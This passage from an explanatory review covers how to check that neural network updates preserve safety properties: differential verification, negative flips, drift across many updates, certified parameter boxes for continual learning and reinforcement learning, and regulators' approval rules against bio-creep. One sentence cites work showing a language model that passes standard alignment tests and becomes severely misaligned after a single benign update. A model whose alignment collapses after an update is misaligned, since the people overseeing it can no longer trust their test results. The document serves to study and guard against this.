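On problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff's median speedup was 15 times for collision avoidance and 325 times for particle jets. Its median speedup over NeuroDiff, on a slightly different form of ε-equivalence, was 43 times for collision avoidance and 4.5 times for digits. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on the digit networks, 110 to VeryDiff's 62.

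VeryDiff reached no verdict within the two-minute limit on about 40 per cent of the digit checks in the table. It reached a verdict on almost every collision-avoidance check, but in half of those cases it found that pruning had changed an output by more than the tolerance. A developer who insisted on that tolerance would have to reject many of these updates, whether or not the changes were harmful.

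Tracking the difference accounts for much of VeryDiff's success with ε-equivalence. On the digit networks in the table, VeryDiff proved 352 checks with the third zonotope, which tracks the difference, and 23 without it. For top-1 equivalence, the third zonotope made the tool slower and slightly reduced the number of proofs, from 895 to 885 in one set of tests and from 1,433 to 1,401 in another.

Teuber and colleagues explain why a bound on how much an update changes a model's outputs may not be enough to prove top-1 equivalence. Suppose the verifier knows that an update can reduce the lead of cat over dog by at most 2. Top-1 equivalence covers every image that the old version labels "cat", including those where cat leads by almost nothing. For those images, the verifier can't conclude from the bound that the new version will keep the label.

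They therefore propose a weaker property, δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires the new version to choose the same class as the old one wherever the old version's confidence is at least δ. Classifiers often use a function called softmax to convert their scores into confidences that add up to 1. At a softmax confidence of 0.9, the top score leads every other score by at least ln 9, or about 2.2, so an update that can reduce this lead by at most 2 can't change the chosen class.

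In one test, the researchers pruned 10 per cent of a jet network's hidden units and trained it for one more pass through the data. VeryDiff proved the property at 0.9 confidence in five minutes. Without the third zonotope, it timed out after ten minutes, having covered only 19 per cent of the input space. Most of the other jet checks failed because the pruned network chose a different class from the original for at least one input.

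The advantage shrinks as the difference between the networks' weights grows. On a set of small networks that classify rice grains, median speedups over the version without difference tracking exceeded a factor of 100 when the total weight difference was below 20. Speedups were smaller for larger differences, and smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two. Teuber and colleagues note that no available equivalence tool has a principled argument for its soundness under floating-point arithmetic. For that reason, they did not test quantized networks, where rounding matters most.

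VeryDiff splits only the input region and does not guarantee completeness. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies branch and bound to relational verification, the broader class of problems that includes these comparisons. Most research on much larger models addresses other questions, such as whether implementations of a model in different software frameworks compute the same thing (*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, 2026).

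### Counting negative flips

When proof isn't feasible, a developer can compare two versions on a labelled test set and look for negative flips, which are inputs that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal them. If accuracy rises from 90 to 91 per cent, the new version may have corrected 5 inputs in every 100 and broken 4 that used to work. Users who relied on those 4 will see a worse product.

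Positive-congruent training is meant to prevent negative flips as the new version is trained. One method penalises the new version for departing from the old one's outputs, with a heavier penalty on examples that the old version got right. This puts less pressure on the new version to repeat the old one's mistakes.

A test set with no negative flips is the statistical counterpart of relative correctness, but it covers only the sampled inputs. *SimCert* (2026) offers an option between testing and proof for compressed networks, using probabilistic certificates of similarity instead of a proof for every input.

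### Small differences over many updates

Suppose every update passes an ε-equivalence check against its predecessor. By the triangle inequality, the total change is no more than the sum of the individual changes, so after n updates

|fₙ(x) − f₀(x)| ≤ n·ε

The limit on the total change from version 0 grows with every update, and a series of versions can reach it. If each update to the small network lowers the output bias by 0.1, every version passes a check with ε = 0.1. Version 0 has a margin of 2, so version 20 has no margin left. Version 21 violates the specification but still passes the check, because it differs from version 20 by only 0.1.

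A total change of n·ε is the worst case. Updates that push in different directions partly cancel, so the total may stay well below that. But the check sets no fixed limit on the total, because the reference version changes with each update. Comparing every version with a fixed reference, such as version 0, would set one.

Negative flips can add up in the same way. An input that version 0 got right and version n gets wrong must have flipped at some update. If each update may break 1 per cent of the test set, 20 updates could break up to 20 per cent of it. Medical statisticians have studied this pattern in repeated approvals.

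Exact agreement carries over through successive updates. If every version chooses the same class as its predecessor on every covered input, the hundredth chooses the same class as the first. The confidence-based property can be lost over several updates, even if each one passes. Suppose version 0 labels an image "cat" with confidence 0.95, and version 1 does so with 0.6. If δ is 0.9, the first update passes. Version 2 can then label the image "dog" and also pass, because version 1's confidence was below δ. Comparing version 2 directly with version 0 would catch the change.

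Developers can also choose how often to compare versions. For programs, Strichman and Godlin list the ideal gap between versions as an open question. For networks, applying the same ε to every tenth version instead of every version would cut the total permitted difference to a tenth. It would also make each comparison harder, because the tools work best when the weights have changed little.

### Carrying a proof forward

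A bound on the difference can do more than limit change. Combined with an earlier proof, it can show that the new version meets the specification. Suppose the old version has a certified bound B, so c·f(x) ≥ B for every covered input, and a differential verifier proves that the update lowers c·f by at most d at any of them. Then

c·g(x) ≥ B − d for all x in X

If d is no greater than B, the new version passes, and B − d is its certified bound. Teuber and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain how a difference bound can help. If an output of the old network is at least 0.6, a small enough difference proves that the new network's output is positive. The limit that Ugare and colleagues prove for changes to the last layer also relies on this reasoning.

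An ε-equivalence proof gives d = 2ε. If no score changes by more than ε, cat's lead over dog can fall by at most 2ε, because cat may lose ε while dog gains ε. Tracking c·f itself usually gives a smaller d. In the two-layer example above, the largest proven drop is 0.32 and version 0 has a certified bound of 2, so the update passes with a bound of 1.68, which is also its true margin.

Unlike a plain comparison with the predecessor, this method adds up the proven drops across versions and subtracts them from the certified bound of version 0. The proof fails once the total exceeds that bound, so a series of small updates cannot lead to an unnoticed violation of the specification. However, the proof can also fail while a version still meets the specification. The table adds two updates to the earlier series, in which the weight out of the first unit moved from −1 to −2.9.

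| Version | Weight from first unit | Largest drop | Carried bound | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | – | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5 | −2.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The update to version 4 restores most of the lost margin, but the carried bound stays at 0.1. The output rises at x = 1 and does not change at x = −1, so the largest drop across all inputs is 0. The bound can rise only if an update provably raises c·f at every covered input. The proof then does not carry over to version 5, even though that version has a comfortable margin of 0.8.

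A loose difference bound makes this worse because the error from each step adds to the total. A developer can restore the bound at any time by verifying the current version in full, but each proof inherited after that typically weakens it again.

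## Certify in advance the region that updates may not leave

Proof reuse and difference bounds both require work after each update. A developer can instead prove beforehand that every version in some region around the current one satisfies the specification. Any update that stays inside the region then needs no new proof. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that this would suit regulators' pre-approved change plans, which let developers make certain updates if they can show in advance that the updates are safe.

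The region is usually a box, which gives every parameter a lower and an upper limit. To check a new version, the developer compares each parameter with its two stored limits. The guarantee does not depend on how the update was trained or on what data, so it holds even if an adversary chose the data.

Testing only the current version gives no such assurance about nearby versions. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that a language model can pass standard black-box alignment tests and then become severely misaligned after a single benign update.

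### Forgetting and weight intervals

The idea comes from continual learning, in which one network learns a series of tasks. Training on a new task often destroys skills the network already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, give the example of a self-driving car that must not forget how to drive in snow after a summer of further training.

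Several common remedies discourage forgetting without ruling it out. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. Learning without forgetting (LwF) instead penalises changes in the network's outputs. Training can still make these changes if they reduce the loss on the new task by more than the penalty they add.

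A hard limit is difficult to compute because the set of weights that work for a task can have any shape, and finding where several such sets overlap is NP-hard in general. Wołczyk and colleagues avoid this by using only boxes, because the overlap of two boxes is another box and is easy to compute.

The InterContiNet algorithm trains the network on each task within the box left by the previous task. It then centres a new box on the trained weights, making each weight's interval as wide as the old box allows, and shrinks the intervals until the worst-case accuracy in the new box reaches a chosen fraction of the accuracy at its centre. In one run, the network reached 95.3 per cent accuracy on the first task. With the fraction set to 95 per cent, no later version could fall below about 90.5 per cent on that task.

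Each box lies inside the previous one, so the earlier guarantees still hold, but the range of allowed updates can only shrink. Suppose a weight may lie anywhere from 0 to 2, and training moves it from 1 to 1.7. The new interval must be symmetric around 1.7 and fit inside the old one, so it runs from 1.4 to 2 at most, and the next version cannot return the weight to 1.

The table shows the network's average accuracy, in per cent, over five tasks after it had learned all of them. Each task is to tell apart two kinds of image.

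| Images and setting | InterContiNet | EWC | LwF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, network told which task applies | 98.9 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST digits, same two labels for every task | 77.8 | 76.9 | 82.8 |
| MNIST digits, choice among all ten digits | 40.7 | 18.9 | 49.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, network told which task applies | 72.6 | 67.3 | 93.0 |

LwF's lead on the photographs suggests that limiting outputs can leave more freedom to learn than limiting weights, perhaps because very different weights can produce similar outputs. *BARRIER* (2026) takes this approach to making networks forget selected information, limiting how much a layer's response can change over chosen ranges of its inputs.

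InterContiNet's guarantees apply only to the training examples. They also exclude networks with batch normalization, a common component whose running statistics change in ways the method can't account for. The guarantees can also be very weak. On CIFAR-10, the researchers set the fraction to 10 per cent, so the guaranteed accuracy was at most 10 per cent, while random guessing between two classes gives 50 per cent.

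### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues study how to find the region. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected region of parameter space that contains the current parameters and in which every version provably satisfies the specification. The current parameters alone form a valid domain, but that domain permits no updates, so they look for the largest domain they can certify.

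Interval bound propagation over the weights certifies the box. The method usually fixes the weights and lets the inputs vary, but here it fixes each data point in turn and lets the weights vary within the box. When a weight and the value it multiplies are both intervals, their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. The calculation takes at most four times as long as running the network normally.

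In the small network f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), suppose each of the four weights may move by up to r in either direction, with r below 1, while the biases stay fixed. At x = 1, the first unit's value lies between 1 − r and 1 + r, and its outgoing weight between −1 − r and −1 + r. The second unit is off. The output is therefore at least

3 − (1 + r)²

By symmetry, the same bound holds at x = −1. Every version in the box has its lowest output at one of these two inputs, so the bound covers the whole range from −1 to 1. The specification therefore holds throughout the box for r up to about 0.73. If only the outgoing weights may change, they can move by up to 2.

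In a real network, the search for a large box has to balance its size against the requirement. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues maximise

size of the box + λ·(δ − certified worst-case error)

where δ is the permitted error. The method adjusts the box and the multiplier λ in turn. While the certified error exceeds δ, λ rises and the box comes under pressure to shrink. Once the requirement holds with room to spare, λ falls and the box can grow. Accuracy changes in jumps, which gives a gradient method nothing to follow, so the search uses the average probability assigned to the correct class. The final certificate uses accuracy itself.

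The largest box is not always the most useful. In one experiment, the search kept widening the intervals of weights that barely affected the output, and boxes from early in the search left more room to learn the next task. The method therefore saves several boxes during the search, and training uses whichever suits the new task best.

If an update would leave the box, the developer projects it back by setting each out-of-range parameter to its nearest limit. After several tasks, the developer computes a box for each one and keeps new versions inside the overlap, where every version meets the requirements of all the earlier tasks.

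### Allowing for a finite sample

The specification in this work concerns the average error over all data of a certain kind, but a developer can only measure it on N examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, supplies a correction. The guarantee fails with probability at most β if

measured error ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 1,000 examples, a 5 per cent chance of failure and a permitted error of 0.10, the correction is about 0.039. The measured error must therefore be at most about 0.061. With 200 examples, the limit drops to about 0.013.

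For a box, the measured error is the interval bound averaged over the sample. The bound on each example covers every version in the box, so one correction is enough for all versions. The developer can make any number of updates within the box without adding to the 5 per cent.

This works only if the sample was not used to choose the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that they hold out the evaluation examples during training, but their pseudocode uses the same sample for training and for the box search, and their formula for the final certificate averages over the same examples as the search. A search that enlarges a box until a sample barely passes tends to select boxes that happen to suit that sample, so the stated failure probability does not strictly follow.

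A developer could fix this by certifying the finished box on fresh examples. Choosing among several saved boxes requires a further correction. For example, to certify ten boxes on the same 1,000 examples, the developer would have to divide the 5 per cent among them, which lowers the permitted measured error to about 0.049.

### What the experiments certified

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran four sets of experiments, and only the smallest network had a certificate for all of its parameters.

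| Experiment | Model | Parameters covered by the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST: five pairs of digits in turn | Two small convolutional layers and one dense layer | All |
| Split-CIFAR-10: five pairs of photograph classes in turn | ResNet18, a standard image network | Last layer only |
| Hate-speech detection | One linear layer on top of a frozen language model | The linear layer |
| Sentiment of text in several languages | One linear layer on top of a frozen language model | The linear layer |

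On Split-MNIST, all the methods retained their performance on old tasks when the network was given the task each image came from. Without that information, average accuracy fell as the number of tasks grew. The new method stayed competitive with EWC and LwF and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. Its boxes left more room for learning than InterContiNet's, which tended to collapse. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the box, compared with 70 seconds for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training.

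The trends were similar on Split-CIFAR-10, although when every task used the same two labels, the guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the other methods achieved in practice. A worst-case guarantee is usually lower than a typical result, so this doesn't mean the certified versions performed worse.

For hate speech, the researchers trained the linear layer on one collection of online comments, computed a box, and updated the layer on each of five other collections. They repeated this with text representations from five language models. The certificates often guaranteed that the layer would keep much of its accuracy on the original comments, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new ones. In the sentiment experiments, a classifier trained on English adapted to other languages about as well as it did with EWC, and occasionally better. Both sets of experiments kept the language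 model's weights fixed, so they do not show that a useful region can be certified for fine-tuning those weights.

A little information about the next task helps the search considerably. On a two-task version of Split-MNIST, accuracy on the second task was 0.20 with an ordinary box. It rose to 0.73 when the researchers used a small sample of the second task to identify the weights it needed most and froze the other 82.5 per cent. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.18. The guarantee for the first task holds even if the sample misrepresents the second.

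Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also suggest that the publisher of a model could let other people fine-tune it within a certified region. The publisher would then need evidence that the fine-tuned model was still inside the region. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, propose certificates that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted base only in permitted ways, such as by a limited amount or in a limited number of weights. Such a certificate doesn't establish that the permitted changes are safe, so the publisher would still have to certify the region.

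### SafeAdapt: a certified region for a policy

The same method has a stricter form in reinforcement learning, where a network called a policy learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) requires the policy to choose a safe action in every state where at least one action is unsafe. An action is unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step.

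The policy's preferred action can switch abruptly, so the search uses the total probability that the policy assigns to safe actions. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability exceeds M/(1 + M), the most likely action must be safe. With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. If their total is above that, at least one of them has a probability above 1/3, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3. Some safe policies fail this test. A policy that gives the only safe action a probability of 0.25 and each of four unsafe actions 0.1875 still prefers the safe action, but it falls short of the threshold of 1/2.

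SafeAdapt finds a large box in which the condition holds in every such state, then clips the policy back into the box after each training step. It checks all the relevant states instead of a sample, so it needs no statistical correction. In return, it relies on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and actions.
- The developer knows which actions are unsafe in each state, and every state has at least one safe action.
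- The original policy already meets the condition.
- After deployment, the policy always takes its most likely action. If it chose at random according to its probabilities, it could still pick an unsafe one.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. They trained a policy on one 4 × 4 grid and then updated it for another with holes in different places. The table gives averages over ten runs.

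| Method | Safe trajectories, original grid | Critical states with a safe choice, original grid | Reward, original grid | Reward, new grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Unconstrained tuning | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

All three methods learned the new grid, but EWC stayed safe on the original one in only six of the ten runs, and unconstrained tuning did so in only one. SafeAdapt always avoided the holes. In one run it no longer reached the goal, which the certificate allows because it covers only safety.

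In a second environment, Poisoned Apple, every method produced only safe trajectories on the original task. However, the policies updated by EWC and unconstrained tuning would have made an unsafe choice in 7 per cent of the critical states. Their trajectories happened not to visit those states, so a developer who tested only trajectories would have missed the problem.

The certificate applies only to the original task, so the policy could still be unsafe on the new one. Staying within the certified region also limited learning more on a larger grid. On an 8 × 8 lake, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe on the original grid, but its success rate on the new one fell to 0.88, while the other two methods stayed at 1.00.

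### Why certified regions are small in deep networks

Changes in successive layers multiply. In the small network, the permitted movement fell from 2 to 0.73 once both layers could change. Suppose a signal passes through a chain of weights, each equal to 1, and their product must not exceed 3. If all the weights rise together, each may rise by 0.73 in a chain of two, by 0.12 in a chain of ten and by 0.02 in a chain of fifty. A better verifier would not permit larger changes, because the envelope itself is narrow in these directions.

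Interval arithmetic shrinks the certified region further because the error from ignoring dependencies grows from layer to layer. *BARRIER* calls this the wrapping effect. Interval arithmetic also allows a different worst case for each example. If one version in the box mislabels image A and another mislabels image B, the certificate counts two errors, even if no version mislabels both.

An interval in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so the search tends to keep early layers almost fixed and allow most of the change in the last few. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may effectively be frozen. The calculation can also become delicate. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the InterContiNet researchers had to adjust the intervals with a learning rate of 10⁻²⁰. Anisimov and colleagues note that a verifier with tighter bounds could replace interval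 arithmetic but would require more computation.

### The region's boundary and the envelope's edge

When an update would move the model outside the certified box, projection puts the new version on the box's boundary. If training on the new task keeps pushing the parameters in the same direction, later versions will stay there. Versions on this boundary are not necessarily at the edge of what the specification allows.

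In the small network with a box of r = 0.73, suppose an update would change the weight connecting the first unit to the output from −1 to −2. Projection stops the weight at −1.73, which puts the new version on the boundary of the box with a margin of 1.27. The margin falls to about 0.01 only in a corner of the box, where the weight into the first unit has also risen to its limit of 1.73. Without projection, the update would also have satisfied the specification, with a margin of 1.

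In larger networks, the boundary and the edge can be much farther apart. In one InterContiNet experiment on images of clothing, the chosen fraction was 5 per cent, so the certificate guaranteed a minimum accuracy of no more than 5 per cent on the first task. The network's actual accuracy on that task stayed above 90 per cent throughout.

A language model's parameters can also move far outside the region where an approximation is known to hold before the model forgets a fact. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) measures how strongly a small language model prefers the correct answer to a factual question over the best alternative. Making the model forget a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than the largest for which the researchers had validated their approximation. That approximation was not a certificate, and five predictions of forgetting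 based on it failed.

The search expands the box until the certified bound only just meets the requirement, so the extra distance between the box and the true edge comes from the looseness of the bound, not from a planned safety reserve. A tighter verifier would certify a larger box, with its boundary closer to the true edge.

The size of the box affects how often updates reach its boundary. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) keeps each weight of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model within the range that rounds to the same stored value, so the compressed file that the developer ships never changes. In a comparison run without this restriction, only about 0.55 per cent of the weights left their ranges over 24 passes through the data. These ranges form a box, but the box is not certified. According to the paper, a certificate for the shipped file does not transfer to the updated model, because the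 two compute different functions.

### A fixed region or a new one around each version

A developer can keep the region computed around version 0 or compute a new one around each version. InterContiNet, SafeAdapt and the basic method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues all keep later versions inside the first region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also offer a variant that stores examples from earlier tasks. If the network cannot learn a new task well enough inside the current region, the variant uses those examples to compute another region around the latest parameters.

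The table compares the two choices in the small network. Each update lowers the weight from the first unit to the output as far as the box allows. The recentred box always lets all four weights move by the same amount. This half-width is the largest that the specification permits, rounded down.

| Version | Weight, fixed box | Margin, fixed box | Weight, recentred box | Margin, recentred box | Half-width of the next recentred box |
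|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 1 | −1.73 | 1.27 | −1.73 | 1.27 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −1.73 | 1.27 | −2.13 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −1.73 | 1.27 | −2.38 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 4 | −1.73 | 1.27 | −2.55 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

Every version in the table satisfies the specification, because the developer certifies each new box against the same requirement. With the fixed box, the weight stops at the first limit. With recentring, it continues in ever smaller steps towards −3, where the margin is zero. Recentring has the benefit of admitting safe versions that the fixed box would block. In the experiments with stored examples, a large store substantially improved learning in the two settings where the network did not know which task applied.

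A fixed box does not prevent all migration. If later updates also raised the weight into the first unit to 1.73, the margin would fall to 0.01 without any version leaving the box. To keep some margin in reserve, the developer can certify a stricter requirement than the specification. If the output must be at least 1 throughout the box, the half-width falls from 0.73 to 0.41, and no later version can have a margin below 1. The same requirement would work with recentred boxes, where the margin could then fall only to 1 instead of to 0.

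A fixed box also limits changes that the specification doesn't cover. At x = 1, version 0 outputs 2, and any version in the box with r = 0.73 outputs between 0.01 and about 2.93. So no later version can differ from version 0 by more than 1.99 at that input, however many updates the developer makes. Recentring the box removes this limit, as does comparing each version only with its predecessor.

Recentring also weakens the overall statistical guarantee, because each new box adds a chance of failure, whereas a fixed box has only one. In the hardest setting, the method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues may compute a new box up to seven times per task, from 200 stored examples of each earlier task. If each box's certificate has a 5 per cent chance of failure, the chance that at least one of the seven fails could reach 35 per cent.

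Research on reinforcement learning uses both fixed and moving reference versions. *SPoRt* limits how far a new policy's action probabilities may depart from those of a fixed, safe base policy, and uses that limit to bound the probability of a violation. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2026), in *Deep SPI*, restrict each update to a neighbourhood of the current policy and prove that, under their conditions, no update makes performance worse. Such a proof makes it safer to move the reference, at least for the quantity it covers. Without one, if a developer recentres the region on the latest version and also sets the permitted error relative to that version, say at one percentage point above its current error, the requirement loosens each time a version gets worse.

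## Compare each version with all earlier ones under an error budget

Medical statisticians worried about standards loosening with each approval, first in drug trials and later in updates to machine-learning software. Their answer is to treat approvals as a series and limit both the total worsening they accept and the test errors caused by chance across the whole series.

These methods estimate a version's average performance from a sample of cases, so a version that falls short will sometimes pass even a careful test by chance.

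### Non-inferiority trials and bio-creep

*Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) defines a non-inferiority trial as a test of whether a new treatment is at most negligibly worse than the standard one. Many drug trials instead aim to show that the new treatment is better. Evidence of non-inferiority is useful when the new treatment has some other advantage, or when a placebo would be unethical because a proven treatment exists.

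The trial needs a tolerance, which medical statisticians call the non-inferiority margin. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, American and European regulators recommend the stricter of two limits. One preserves a share of the standard drug's effect, typically at least half, and the other is the smallest clinically acceptable difference between the drugs.

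Suppose a drug cures 20 more patients in every 100 than a placebo. If only the first limit applies, a successor passes if it cures 10 more than the placebo. Once that successor becomes the standard, the next drug need only cure 5 more, and the one after that 2.5. This gradual loss, called bio-creep, can happen even though every drug in the series passed its trial.

Halving at every step is the worst case. A drug whose true shortfall equals the tolerance normally has only a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, so creep usually happens in smaller steps. Flaws in a trial can raise that chance. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that the chance of a false pass can rise to 8 to 10 per cent if 10 per cent of participants switch to the other treatment, because switching makes the two groups more alike.

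*Through the looking glass* explains that a trial unable to detect differences will fail to show that a drug is superior, but may well "show" that it is not inferior. Software comparisons have the same weakness, because random errors in a test set's labels shrink the measured gap between two versions, which makes a worse version look acceptable.

The study of regulators' tolerances concluded from registered and published trials that the choice of tolerance does not protect against degradation on average. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about coronary stents and heart valves, where manufacturers may test each generation only against the one before.

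One remedy is to keep an old reference. *A victim of its own progress*, on drugs that prevent migraine, recommends basing the tolerance at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials. Another remedy is to compare all the candidates at once. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* does this for treatment lengths, which researchers might otherwise shorten step by step, comparing each only with the last one that passed.

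### When is an update acceptable?

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019; journal version in *Biometrics*, 2021) asked in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* whether bio-creep could affect diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had until then approved only "locked" algorithms, but it had just proposed letting companies deploy updates under a protocol agreed in advance. They concluded that bio-creep is a greater risk for software than for drugs because companies can modify and release software so quickly.

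The study judges a classifier by two measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the classifier clears. An update is acceptable relative to a reference version if

- neither measure is lower than the reference version's by more than the tolerance ε, and
- at least one measure is higher.

The tolerance allows useful trades, such as a large gain in sensitivity for a small loss of specificity. It also allows a developer to go downhill through a series of trades. With ε = 0.05, consider these three versions:

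| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable relative to predecessor? | Acceptable relative to version 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 | yes | no |

Each update loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other. After two updates, both measures are lower than at the start. A developer who repeats the cycle can lower both as far as they will go, while each update remains acceptable relative to the version it replaced.

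### Four approval rules

Feng, Emerson and Simon compared four rules for approving updates, along with the two extremes of approving everything and approving nothing after version 0. Each of the four rules uses statistical tests with a chosen level, the highest permitted probability of passing an unacceptable version.

| Rule | Reference version | Limit on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Latest approved version | 0.05 for each test |
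| Baseline | Version 0 | 0.05 for each test |
| BAC (bad approval count) | All approved versions | Expected number of bad approvals in a recent window |
| BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) | All approved versions | Same count, relative to the number of proven improvements |

Limiting the error rate of each test does not limit the total number of errors. If a developer proposes 200 unacceptable versions and tests each at a level of 0.05, up to 10 of them could pass by chance on average.

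BAC therefore gives the developer an allowance for the whole series. It counts an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any version approved earlier. In the simulations, the expected number of bad approvals could not exceed 0.2 in a window of 15 time points. A proposal goes through the following steps:

1. The developer assigns the proposal part of the allowance, say 0.02.
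2. The developer compares it with the oldest approved version, at a level of 0.02, using patient data that arrived after the proposal.
3. If it passes, the developer compares it with the next oldest version at the same level, and continues in this way up to the latest one.
4. The developer approves the proposal if it passes every comparison. If it fails one, the developer can look again as more data arrive, until a maximum waiting time runs out. The 0.02 has to cover all of these looks.

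Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure is called gate-keeping. It lets the developer use the full 0.02 in every comparison instead of dividing it among them. Suppose a proposal is acceptable relative to versions 0 and 1 but not relative to versions 2 and 3. It can be approved only if it wrongly passes the comparison with version 2, which has at most a 0.02 chance of happening. The comparison with version 3 can only make a wrong approval less likely.

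Managing the allowance over time is called alpha-investing, where alpha is a test's level. At 0.02 per proposal, ten proposals use up the whole 0.2. The developer can test an eleventh only when the first drops out of the window and frees its 0.02. If the window were infinitely long, none of the allowance would ever be freed. The developer would have to test later proposals at ever lower levels, which require ever stronger evidence, until hardly any update could pass, a problem statisticians call alpha-death.

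BABR permits more bad approvals as the developer improves the model. An approved version becomes a benchmark when tests show that it is superior to the previous benchmark, with no tolerance for worsening. The rule limits the ratio of bad approvals to one plus the number of benchmarks. Dividing by the number of approvals would be easier to exploit, because a developer could inflate that number by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

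Under both rules, the allowance renews, but the comparisons always go back to version 0. On each measure, a new version must therefore stay within ε of the best value any approved version has reached. The total worsening accepted over the series is then at most ε, apart from test errors. If each version were compared only with its predecessor, the total could grow with the number of updates.

### What the simulations found

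Feng, Emerson and Simon ran each simulation 50 times with a tolerance of 0.05. In one simulation, the proposals gradually worsened over 200 time points through the kind of trade shown above. In another, they improved for 15 time points, then alternately declined for ten and improved for ten until time 100. The table shows the last approved version and the average number of approved versions, counting version 0.

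| Rule | Worsening: specificity | Worsening: sensitivity | Versions approved | Alternating: each measure | Versions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 locked | 0.787 | 0.788 | 1 | 0.697 | 1 |
| Reset | 0.719 | 0.715 | 9.9 | 0.801 | 3.7 |
| Baseline | 0.778 | 0.779 | 2.2 | 0.749 | 43.4 |
| BAC | 0.781 | 0.778 | 2.0 | 0.799 | 2.9 |
| BABR | 0.782 | 0.777 | 1.9 | 0.799 | 2.9 |

When the proposals worsened, Reset lost about 0.07 on both measures, more than the tolerance for a single update. BAC and BABR typically approved one update and then stopped. Baseline did about as well as BAC and BABR, because a fixed reference is enough when version 0 is the best version.

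Baseline failed in the alternating case. Version 0 was weak, so almost every later proposal was acceptable relative to it, including those made during a decline. The approved version therefore rose and fell with the proposals and ended with about half of the improvement that BAC kept. The size of this gap depends on where in the cycle the simulation stopped, which was during a decline. Averaged over the whole run, the gap was smaller, with a specificity of 0.765 for Baseline and 0.786 for BAC.

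Reset gave the best result in the alternating case, slightly ahead of BAC. The declining proposals in this case had no gain on one measure to offset a loss on the other, so comparing them with only the latest version stopped most of them. Reset's weakness is therefore specific to losses that look like acceptable trades.

When proposed updates were good, the stricter rules delayed improvements but had little effect on final performance. In a simulation where the developer retrained a model on a growing data set, every rule ended with specificity and sensitivity of about 0.95. Average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.825 under BAC, 0.840 under Reset and 0.922 when every update went through. With large improvements at every step, it was 0.753 under BAC and 0.771 under Reset.

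### Limits of the error guarantee

The guarantees assume that patients and data sources stay the same. In one simulation, the ranking of versions changed over time, so a version that was worse on average looked better in some periods. BAC approved some of these versions and ended with a specificity of 0.632, compared with 0.772 for the locked model. Feng, Emerson and Simon recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using BAC or BABR. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) makes the same criticism of this kind of error control and looks for approval methods that work when data change.

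The window also limits BAC's guarantee. An expected 0.2 bad approvals in 15 time points could add up to between two and three over 200 time points. A longer window would lower this total but slow down good updates. The study concludes that its rules cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss of performance. It suggests that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule handling updates in between.

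In their 2021 rejoinder, Feng, Emerson and Simon agree with commentators on the study that the rules need substantial extensions before anyone can know whether they are safe in practice. The simulations are small, and their simulated developers follow simple scripts. The simulations show that bio-creep can occur under plausible rules, but not how often it occurs in real products.

### Why a reused test set becomes weaker

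BAC and BABR test each proposal on data collected after the developer proposed it. Labelled medical data are expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse one test set for every version. The developer then learns something about that set from each result. A developer who keeps the changes that pass and drops the rest will unintentionally select versions that suit the set's accidental features.

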